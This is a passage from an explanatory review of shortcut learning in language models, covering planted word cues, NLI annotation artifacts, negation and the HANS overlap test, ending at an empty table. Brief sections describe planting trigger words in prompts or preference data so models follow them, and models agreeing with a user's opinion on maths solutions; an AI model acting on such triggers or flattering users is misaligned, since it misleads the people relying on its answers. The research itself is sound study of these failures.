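# Shortcut learning in large language models: word, overlap, position, style and concept cues, and how to tell them apart

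## What a shortcut is and how one is measured

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model relies on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer in its training data, instead of doing the intended task. Researchers also call it reliance on spurious correlations, dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the faces of the people asking them. In language models, the cue can be a single word, the overlap between two texts, the position of an answer, or the style or subject of a text.

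*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the name "Spielberg", which often appears in positive film reviews. A model trained on such reviews may answer "positive" whenever it meets the name. This rule works on new reviews as long as most of those that mention Spielberg are favourable, but it fails on a hostile review of a Spielberg film, which a human reader would easily classify. The word "boring" is also associated with one label, but it is a legitimate cue because a competent reader would use it too.

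*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three also work on new pictures made in the same way, so a good score on those pictures cannot show which rule the network has learned. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between shape and location, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned to go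 by location.

The same holds for text. Researchers usually draw the test set at random from the same collection as the training data, so it contains the same accidental links between cues and labels. Exposing a shortcut requires an anti-shortcut test set, in which the link is reversed or broken.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, which writers often conflate. A spurious correlation exists when a feature that is irrelevant to the task correlates with the label in the data. It becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. A watery background is irrelevant if the task is to recognise water birds by their appearance, but relevant if the task is to sort birds by habitat.

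A cue can predict the label in a dataset without a model relying on it. MultiNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that the odds of a contradiction in MultiNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs, but that figure cannot show whether any given model uses the word. So they trained two models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), on MultiNLI, edited suspected cues out of the text and checked whether the predictions changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six, though both were trained on the same data.

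### Three families of tasks

Most experiments on shortcuts in language models use one of three kinds of task. In text classification, the model assigns a single text a label from a fixed list, such as a rating for a review, an emotion for a comment, or "offensive" or "not offensive" for a post.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". For example, the premise "A woman is playing the cello" entails "A woman is playing an instrument", contradicts "Nobody is playing anything" and is neutral towards "The woman is playing well".

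Question answering takes two forms here. In extractive question answering, the model must pick out the span of a given passage that answers the question. In multiple-choice question answering, it chooses from listed options. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes question answering, which requires finding or selecting information, from reasoning, which requires producing new conclusions.

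A task's format limits which cues its inputs can contain. Word overlap between texts, for example, can be a cue in NLI and extractive question answering, which always involve two texts, but not in classifying a single review.

### Where a model picks a shortcut up

A model can learn a shortcut during fine-tuning, which is further training of its weights on examples of one task. This training lowers the average error on those examples, but it does not distinguish between a cue that a reader would accept as a reason for the answer and one that only correlates with the answer in those examples.

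In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), Du, He and colleagues trace many shortcuts of fine-tuned models to how people made the training data. In NLI datasets, crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, and their "entailment" hypotheses were on average shorter than their "neutral" ones. Du and colleagues infer that workers tended to write entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. A model can then learn to predict entailment from shared words.

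Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, a common last stage in building a chatbot, can also teach a model shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes training data in which 90% of the preferred answers contain a random date such as 1947 and none of the rejected answers do, so a date identifies the preferred answer regardless of the question.

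A model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt, without any change to its weights. In in-context learning, the user puts a few labelled examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a trigger, either the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the demonstrations that had one label. They then added the same trigger to test reviews that had the opposite label. With "movie" as the trigger, the accuracy of GPT-2 large on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was following the trigger rather than guessing.

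Tang and colleagues also checked that the trigger did not hurt accuracy by itself. Using prompts with the trigger on clean reviews changed accuracy by a few points in either direction, and using clean prompts on reviews with the trigger changed it by less than four points. The trigger in a review did harm only when demonstrations had paired it with a label, and one such demonstration among eight was enough. The models, GPT-2 and OPT, were already old in 2023, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026.

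A model also has preferences that come from neither the task's training data nor the prompt. Song and colleagues call these "instinctive" shortcuts, in contrast to "acquired" ones. Examples include favoring certain label names regardless of the prompt and favoring options in certain positions in a list. GPT-4, a model from 2023, provides another example on ciphers that replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. It scored at least 50% for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% for all the others. Song and colleagues attribute such preferences to the mix of text in pretraining and to later instruction tuning.

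Song and colleagues use "acquired" only for what a model picks up from demonstrations. The term excludes cues learned in fine-tuning on a task, which most of the older literature studies. Song and colleagues also warn that instinctive preferences can distort experiments on acquired ones, and figures for this problem appear below.

### Planting a cue and then reversing it

The most direct way to measure a shortcut is to create one. Zhou and colleagues did this with reviews from the website Yelp, which carry ratings from 1 to 5, and the word "honestly", which ought to have no bearing on the rating. They first removed the word from all the reviews. Then they put it back at the start of a randomly chosen sentence, in a share of reviews that rose with the rating: 0% of the reviews rated 1, 25% of those rated 2, then 50%, 75% and 100%. A strength setting, λ, between 0 and 1, multiplies these shares,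 so that for a review with rating r

P("honestly" appears) = λ × (r − 1) / 4.

They fine-tuned models on training sets with λ values of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The ordinary test set always had a λ of 1. The anti-shortcut test set reversed the shares, so that "honestly" appeared in every review rated 1 and in none rated 5.

All five ratings are equally common, so guessing gets 20% right. The rule "answer 5 if the word is there and 1 if it is not" gets every five-star and one-star review right on the ordinary test set, so it scores 40% without using the reviewer's opinion of the restaurant. On the anti-shortcut set it scores zero. A model that relies on the opinions in the review should do equally well on both sets.

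After training at full strength (λ = 1), BERT scored 63.4% on the ordinary test set and 36.4% on the anti-shortcut set. This 27-point gap is the measure of the shortcut. Training at λ = 0.8 cut the gap to 8.5 points, and training at λ = 0.6 cut it to 2.8. The gap probably falls so steeply because every five-star review in the training data contains the shortcut word at full strength, while one in five lacks it at λ = 0.8, and BERT has to recognise those reviews by other means.

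Zhou and colleagues also tested BERT on the unmodified reviews, where it scored 54.0% after training with the cue at full strength and 61.0% after training with it at 0.6. The shortcut therefore lowers accuracy even when the cue hasn't been reversed. Ordinary reviews seldom contain "honestly", so a model that treats the word's absence as evidence against five stars will make mistakes on them too.

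The larger model was not better protected in this experiment. Macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights all ratings equally, fell from 0.51 to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and from 0.72 to 0.16 for the 13-billion version. Planting a cue shows that a model will pick up a cue of a given strength, but not whether real reviews contain one that strong.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) is the newest study to use this design. It tested six open-weight models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. One task was to tell biographies of attorneys from biographies of paralegals, with the person's gender as the cue. The other was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, with an opinion from the user, such as "I think this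 solution is correct", as the cue. In the skewed training data, a particular value of the cue appeared in 95% of examples with one label and 5% of examples with the other. The test data reversed these proportions.

The table gives their AUROC on the reversed test data, averaged over the six models. AUROC is the chance that a model correctly ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other; guessing gives 0.5. The fine-tuned models here had learned to predict only the label.

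| Training | Attorney or paralegal (cue: gender) | Maths solution correct or not (cue: user's opinion) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuning on skewed data | 0.378 | 0.077 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.945 | 0.791 |

Fine-tuning took the models from ranking most biography pairs correctly to doing worse than chance. On the maths problems, they were already far below chance before fine-tuning because they tended to agree with the user, and the skewed data made this only slightly worse. Without the first row, an experimenter would have blamed the training data for a preference the models already had. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the figures show that the problem persisted after the BERT era but provide little evidence about the strongest systems.

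### Adding a cue without changing the answer

To measure the preferences that a model brings with it, an experimenter can skip training and edit the test items. The difficulty is that an edit may change the correct label as well, and then a drop in accuracy means nothing. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, dealt with this by means of a small point of logic. Let q be the premise of an NLI item and s a statement that is always true. Then "q and s" is true in exactly the cases in which q is true:

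q ∧ s ≡ q.

Whatever followed from q still follows, and whatever contradicted q still contradicts it, so the correct label does not change. The same reasoning applies to an addition to the hypothesis.

They started from 3,000 MultiNLI pairs, balanced across the three labels. For the negation test, they added a clause such as "and green is not red" to the end of each hypothesis, which introduces a "not" without changing the meaning. For the position test, they repeated a clause such as "and red is red" five times at the start or end of the premise or the hypothesis, to see whether the position of the useful text matters. They measured the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the edited ones under four kinds of prompt, with and without demonstrations and with and without step-by-step reasoning. One of the six negation clauses, "and history never change", is a commonplace at best rather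 than a logical truth.

Only these two tests use the always-true clauses. For three others, all on overlap, Yuan and colleagues took sentences from HANS, an existing set of NLI items. For the last, on style, they used a program to rewrite the premises in biblical English, so the labels are reliable only to the extent that the rewriting preserves the premises' meaning.

Accuracy may fall after such an edit because the model uses the cue or because the unusual added text distracts it. Yuan and colleagues found cases that fit the second explanation, in which a model's written reasoning focused on the repeated clause and left out the relevant sentence. The types of errors a model makes help to distinguish the two explanations. When negation words were added, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered "contradiction" more often, as they would if they associated negation with contradiction.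 There is no particular reason to expect distraction alone to favor that label.

### Five types and four published lists

The cues in these experiments fall into five main types.

| Type | The rule runs from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon shortcut | a word, phrase or symbol to a label | A review that contains "honestly" gets a high rating. |
| Overlap shortcut | the words two texts share to a label or an answer | From "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" the model infers "The actor encouraged the lawyer". |
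| Position shortcut | the place of something in the input to an answer | The answer stood in the same sentence of every training passage, so the model takes its answer from that sentence in new passages. |
| Style shortcut | the way a text is written to a label | A review in formal English gets a high rating and one in casual English a low rating. |
| Concept shortcut | what a text is about, in whatever words, to a label | A beer review that also discusses the aroma gets a high rating for palate. |

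The overlap example comes from Yuan and colleagues, the position example from Du and colleagues, and the other three from Zhou and colleagues. No two published lists agree, mostly because the researchers who made them were considering different tasks.

Du and colleagues, who wrote mainly about fine-tuned models with fewer than a billion parameters, list lexical, overlap, position and style cues, but not concept cues. Song and colleagues list the same four under "acquired" shortcuts and add concept cues and what they call group dynamics, the influence of the other options or demonstrations on a model's choice. For example, a model may favor an odd number because the other options are even, or repeat the label that occurs most often in the prompt.

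Zhou and colleagues divide shortcuts into occurrence, style and concept, with seven subtypes. Occurrence covers a single term, a set of synonyms or a category of words. Style covers a text's register or a particular author's way of writing. Concept covers the presence of a subject or the opinion a text expresses about it. The scheme omits overlap, because they study only single texts, and it also omits position.

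Yuan and colleagues instead split overlap into three shortcuts, according to whether the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, as an unbroken sequence or as a complete grammatical unit. Their other three shortcuts are negation, position and style. Negation is the only lexicon shortcut they include, and they leave out concept shortcuts.

Newer work depends less on a fixed list of cues. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose cues and tag each one as lexical, structural or relational, but they used the tags only to make the proposals more varied.

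The lists also differ on where a given cue belongs. In one test, Zhou and colleagues opened each review with a sentence that named either a country or a city, and tied countries to high ratings and cities to low ones. They classify this cue under occurrence, as a category of words, while Song and colleagues use nearly the same example for concept. Concept fits the experiment better, because none of the countries and cities in the test reviews appeared in the training reviews. A model could therefore apply the cue to the test reviews only if it had learned something about countries and cities in general, not just which ratings went with particular names.

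## Single words that predict the label: negation in natural language inference

The best-known lexicon shortcut links a negation word, such as "no" or "nobody", to the label "contradiction". It comes from how researchers collected NLI data. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI, 2015), which has more than 550,000 sentence pairs, they showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. The caption became the premise, and each sentence became a hypothesis, labeled according to the instruction the worker had followed. MultiNLI used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, phone calls and other sources.

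In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred from the finished hypotheses that workers used a few tricks to write them quickly. To write an entailed sentence, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they added a detail or a purpose that the caption didn't mention. For a contradiction, they negated something or described the people in the photograph as asleep, which rules out almost any activity. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts.

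SNLI's guidelines probably encouraged some of these habits. They included an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick". In the finished data, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses.

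### Classifying a hypothesis without its premise

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so one sentence alone should not reveal it. In 2018, two groups tested this by training classifiers on hypotheses and labels without the premises. They compared the classifiers' accuracy with that of always giving the most common label, which is right about a third of the time on SNLI and MultiNLI.

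Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by its single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, against a baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3% on other kinds, against baselines of about 35%.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from each of ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. Its proportional gains over the baseline were largest on these two datasets, the only ones for which people had written hypotheses to fit a label. On four of the other eight, the network did no better than the baseline.

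A high score without the premise does not always come from artifacts. One dataset has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and a classifier can get many of these right using world knowledge. In another, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often made the sentences ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that their classifier had labelled correctly. Only 20% of the 50 that were not entailed were grammatical, compared with 88% of the 50 that were entailed.

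To find the words that gave the label away, they calculated the share of the hypotheses containing a word w that had the label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w).

A word that carries no information about the label would score about one third for each label in SNLI. The table gives some of the highest-scoring words they list.

| Label | Words in SNLI hypotheses, with p(l \| w) |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "instrument" (0.90), "least" (0.90), "Humans" (0.88), "activity" (0.86) |
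| Neutral | "tall" (0.93), "win" (0.88), "birthday" (0.85), "because" (0.83) |
| Contradiction | "Nobody" (1.00), "asleep" (0.91), "alone" (0.90), "sleeping" (0.88), "no" (0.84), "cat" (0.84) |

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that "cat" is there because many of the photographs show dogs.

Each of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most strongly associated with contradiction occurred in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) used a list of 27 negation words, and its counts imply that about 2% of SNLI's hypotheses and 15% of MultiNLI's contain one. Negation is the clearest of these cues, but it is so rare in SNLI that the 67% must come mostly from many other small ones.

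### Whether models trained on both sentences use the words

To test whether models trained on full sentence pairs rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the other two had slightly larger gaps.

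They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that, but the hard items may also be harder for other reasons, for example because the sentences are related more subtly. A model that used only the cues would have got nearly all the hard items wrong, so these models must also have used the premise.

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a contrary result. The experimenters removed the premises from MultiNLI's test items, but not from the training data. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a similar model, fell to between 35% and 36%, the same as the baseline, while an older type of network still scored 45%. The three models had evidently not learned to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. However, they never saw inputs without a premise in training, so the test cannot show how much weight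 they give to a "not" when a premise is present. Editing the word while keeping the premise is a more direct test, and in the *UNMASK* experiments it showed that BERT relied on most of the cues examined.

Removing such a cue from the data is difficult. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and its absence becomes a sign of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing artifacts across the labels.

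Other researchers have changed the training instead, for example by giving less weight to examples that a weak, cue-driven model already gets right. Mendelson and Belinkov studied several such methods using BERT models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which negation words also correlate with the label. They trained a simple classifier to detect a cue, such as a negation word in the hypothesis, from the model's internal representation of the sentence pair. Methods that made a model's predictions depend less on a cue generally made the cue easier to detect in that representation. A model that does better on an anti-shortcut test set may therefore still represent the cue.

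### Adding a "not" that changes nothing

Yuan and colleagues ran their negation test on larger models without fine-tuning them. The test adds an always-true clause, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after adding the clause for four of their eight main models. Guessing would get a third of the items right.

| Model | Plain prompt | With demonstrations | With step-by-step reasoning | With both |
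|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 → 54.3 | 83.9 → 49.7 | 81.3 → 58.3 | 83.0 → 67.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 → 53.1 | 77.9 → 45.6 | 72.7 → 65.2 | 72.4 → 63.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 → 39.8 | 61.7 → 50.0 | 64.7 → 51.5 | 71.7 → 53.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 → 54.6 | 59.1 → 50.3 | 56.3 → 49.2 | 60.6 → 47.5 |

GPT-4 lost 31 points with the plain prompt, but not all of that loss is due to the negation. In Yuan and colleagues' position test, where the repeated clauses contain no negation, GPT-4 still fell to 67.4%. This suggests that a good part of the loss came from adding odd text, with or without a negation. The two tests differ in the length and placement of the added text, so subtracting one loss from the other would not isolate the effect of "not". The shift in GPT-4's answers towards "contradiction" is better evidence for a negation shortcut.

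Accuracy alone can mislead. With the plain prompt, Llama 2 13B's accuracy hardly changed, even though its answers also shifted toward "contradiction". The model had tended to answer "entailment" on the original items, so the extra "contradiction" answers may have fixed about as many errors as they introduced.

Step-by-step reasoning made the drop smaller for GPT-4 and much smaller for Gemini-Pro, but did not help Llama 2 13B. Meta's newer Llama 3 models (2024) were still affected. The 70-billion-parameter version's score fell from 74.5% to 59.7% with the plain prompt and from 79.0% to 62.1% with step-by-step reasoning.

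The same kind of clause hurt performance much less when models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. GPT-4's score fell from 93.0% to 90.2%, and the largest drop among the eight models was 8 points. Answers again shifted towards "negative", as expected. No one seems to have published results of this test for models from 2025 or 2026.

### Neutral words planted in the training data

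Negation has some connection with contradiction in ordinary language, but a planted word may have no natural connection with the label it predicts. Zhou and colleagues, for example, planted "honestly" in Yelp reviews so that it was tied to high ratings. They repeated the experiment on short texts from Go Emotions labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. In another version, they replaced "honestly" with a random choice from 15 phrases of similar meaning, such as "to be honest" and "frankly speaking".

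The table gives macro F1 on the ordinary test set and then on the anti-shortcut set, after fine-tuning with the cue at full strength.

| Model | Yelp, "honestly" | Yelp, 15 phrases | Emotions, "honestly" | Emotions, 15 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .625 → .314 | .634 → .431 | .834 → .353 | .826 → .489 |
| Llama 2 7B | .514 → .472 | .558 → .499 | .761 → .442 | .656 → .572 |
| Llama 2 13B | .723 → .161 | .439 → .297 | .675 → .565 | .752 → .730 |
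| Llama 3 8B | .555 → .456 | .701 → .691 | .714 → .485 | .765 → .574 |

The collapse of Llama 2 13B on Yelp is weak evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. On the emotion data, the smaller model lost more than the larger one (.32 versus .11). The 13B model's collapse on Yelp was also not statistically significant in Zhou and colleagues' test, although the smaller model's drop of .04 was, which suggests that the 13B results varied widely between runs.

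Spreading the cue over 15 phrases made the drop smaller in seven of the eight comparisons, probably because each phrase appeared less often in training. The models still learned the cue in many cases, but they could have done so by learning 15 separate rules rather than by grouping the phrases by meaning, since the training and test texts used the same list.

### Letters, signs and words planted in the prompt

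Tang and colleagues found that a cue can affect GPT-2 and OPT, a family of open models from Meta, even if it has little meaning. Besides "movie" and "This is a shortcut", they inserted letter strings such as "cf", signs such as "$", common words such as "water" and rare words such as "solipsism" into demonstrations with one label. The effects were broadly similar, though signs affected the smallest GPT-2 model more and rare words affected OPT slightly more.

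A trigger sentence usually reduced accuracy more than a trigger word. The 13-billion-parameter OPT model scored 96.0% on one set of original film reviews, and its accuracy fell by 21 points with the word and 34 with the sentence. On a test of offensive language, its accuracy started at 80.1% and fell by 15 points with the word and 32 with the sentence.

The trigger had a stronger effect when it was repeated within a demonstration or placed at the end of the text, and a weaker effect when there were more demonstrations. Surprisingly, a trigger in one of eight demonstrations harmed performance more than a trigger in four of the eight. Tang and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of how readily the models detect a possible shortcut.

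They also concluded that larger models rely on such triggers more, but their figures only partly support this. The smaller GPT-2 model lost hardly any accuracy with the word trigger because its accuracy was already near chance, at about 50%. Averaged over three sets of reviews, the word trigger lowered the accuracy of the four OPT models by 10, 6, 9 and 20 points, from smallest to largest, so only the largest model had a clearly bigger drop. With the sentence trigger, the drops were 30, 34, 31 and 33 points, which show no clear trend.

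In a further test, the models had to extract the name of a film's director from a sentence. The demonstrations had a marker such as "##" on both sides of the director's name, and the test sentences had it around an actor's name instead. The OPT models lost between 3 and 16 points. This loss was smaller than in classification, and Tang and colleagues suggest the reason is that the marker had no fixed place in the text.

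### Word cues in recent data and models

Language models now write much of the data that once came from crowd workers, and they leave stronger word cues than the workers did. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. They trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. The classifier reached 72% accuracy on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

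The result for GPT-4 comes from repetition, not poor labels. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4 training set of about 134,000 pairs, mostly to contradict some other activity. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as often. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

Some of the cues carried over from human data to machine data. A BERT model trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than on new human-written ones. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), an extended version of the study, found that a simple classifier using only ten words scored above 60% on each machine-written set but barely beat the baseline on SNLI. Several of the words that predict the label, such as "There"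 for entailment, also appear in the prompt's example, so the models may have copied them. The machine-written data did not go through the filtering that many dataset builders apply, and no one seems to have repeated the test on hypotheses written by a model from 2025 or 2026.

Evidence on how the newest models respond to word cues is mostly indirect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested prompts containing typing errors or fillers such as "um" and "you know", which did not point to an answer. With one word in ten affected, swapped letters cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on school maths problems from 84.5% to 56.9%. Fillers left it at 84.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 90.8% over four benchmarks without errors and 81.5% when some letters were replaced by those on neighbouring keys. With its reasoning mode on, its average fell further, from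 90.5% to 75.8%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to how models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A misspelling breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments, which then take up a large share of the model's attention, while "um" adds a familiar token and leaves the others intact. Replacing the internal representations of misspelled tokens with those of nearby correct ones raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a sample of maths problems from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% when the problems had no errors. This failure differs from a lexicon shortcut because the errors are not tied to any answer. But irrelevant words such as fillers do little harm in themselves, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a trigger did harm only after demonstrations had paired it with a label.

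Irrelevant text can still have a large effect if someone selects it for that purpose. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports a search for prompts that are unrelated to the task but change a model's behaviour. The search worked on models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters without access to their internals. It scored candidate prompts using labelled examples, but did not test whether a model had linked a particular word to a label.

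### Which kinds of word serve most often

Published accounts differ on which words models rely on most. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) lists function words, numbers and negation words as typical examples. The study measured how much each word contributed to a fine-tuned model's prediction on MultiNLI and other tasks, and found that the top words were often ones like "only" that are both frequent and associated with a label. In a review of later work on in-context learning, Song and colleagues report that models rely more on content words and short word sequences than on function words.

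Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers rank the words. A score that gives weight to frequency, as in the 2021 work, ranks function words highest. The share p(l | w) ignores frequency and favors distinctive content words such as "asleep". The source of the data also matters. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "to" and "for" are the two most frequent give-away words for "neutral", because GPT-4 tended to add a purpose, while "swimming" and "pool" lead the list for "contradiction". Negation words are the only group that appears in nearly all of these accounts, and they are the most studied.

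## Words shared by two texts: the HANS test

A negation word can give the label away within a single sentence, but an overlap shortcut depends on both texts.

Word overlap is correlated with entailment in NLI training data, probably because annotators can quickly write an entailed sentence by deleting part of the premise, as Du and colleagues suggested. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that 2,419 of the 392,702 MultiNLI training pairs had a hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise, and 89% of those pairs were entailed. When the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise, the share rose to 95%. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis is therefore seldom wrong in training.

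The 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shallow rule, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

Word overlap is also linked to entailment in newer datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026) describes a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures and measures overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sentences. Filtering narrowed the differences, but overlap was still 0.41 for entailed pairs, 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs. A rule that chose among the three labels using only overlap had an F1 score of 54% on the normal part of the filtered dataset and 40% on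 the hard part.

### Three rules and where they fail

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test three rules, each a special case of the one before it.

| Rule: a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis | Why the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | In the premise, the actor is the one who paid. |
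| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | The doctor danced, and "near the actor" only gives the doctor's location. |
| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | "If" leaves open whether the artist slept. |

For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates for which the rule gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with different words to make 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000. Items for a broader rule never fit a narrower one. For example, the hypothesis of a lexical overlap item is never an unbroken run of words from the premise.

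To guard against other explanations, HANS uses nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the premise. HANS also uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MultiNLI's training data.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a non-entailed item was neutral or a contradiction. A model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

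### Why the results have to be split

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN works from a diagram of the sentence's grammar, and BERT was then among the best models available. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with HANS items grouped by correct label.

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
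|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT got nearly all the entailed items right and nearly all the others wrong, as a model would if it followed the three rules. Its average over the six HANS columns is 55%, slightly better than guessing, but a model that guessed would get about half of each group right.

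People's errors follow a different pattern. The 95 crowd workers whose answers counted scored 76% overall, 75% on entailed items and 77% on non-entailed items, so shared words probably did not cause their errors. Three linguists scored 97%.

A model that always answered "entailment" would produce the same split without using overlap. The MultiNLI scores rule this out here, because such a model would be right only about a third of the time on a test with three labels.

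BERT correctly classified 39% of items that paired sentences like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Earlier tests had shown that BERT could match verbs with their subjects, so it probably had the necessary grammatical information. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI provided too little signal for BERT to learn to apply that information to inference.

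They then added 30,000 items from the same templates to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS and stayed at about 84% on MultiNLI. But some of this gain came from new shortcuts. In one run, they left out entailed items with passive premises but kept non-entailed items with passive premises, and BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. Another group wrote non-entailed pairs that compare two things using the same words. On these pairs, the added training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

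Researchers still get similar results from BERT. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed overlap, subsequence and constituent items. The best debiasing method that preserved accuracy on entailed items raised these to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%, so the subsequence rule was the hardest to remove. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT with the usual three passes through MultiNLI, and it answered "entailment" to 94.7% of HANS items. They note that more than ten passes improved its HANS accuracy significantly.

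### Larger models given only a prompt

Yuan and colleagues tested models on 3,000 HANS items for each rule, without fine-tuning. When they used demonstrations, they chose three random MultiNLI examples. The table gives percentage accuracy on entailed items, then on non-entailed items.

| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
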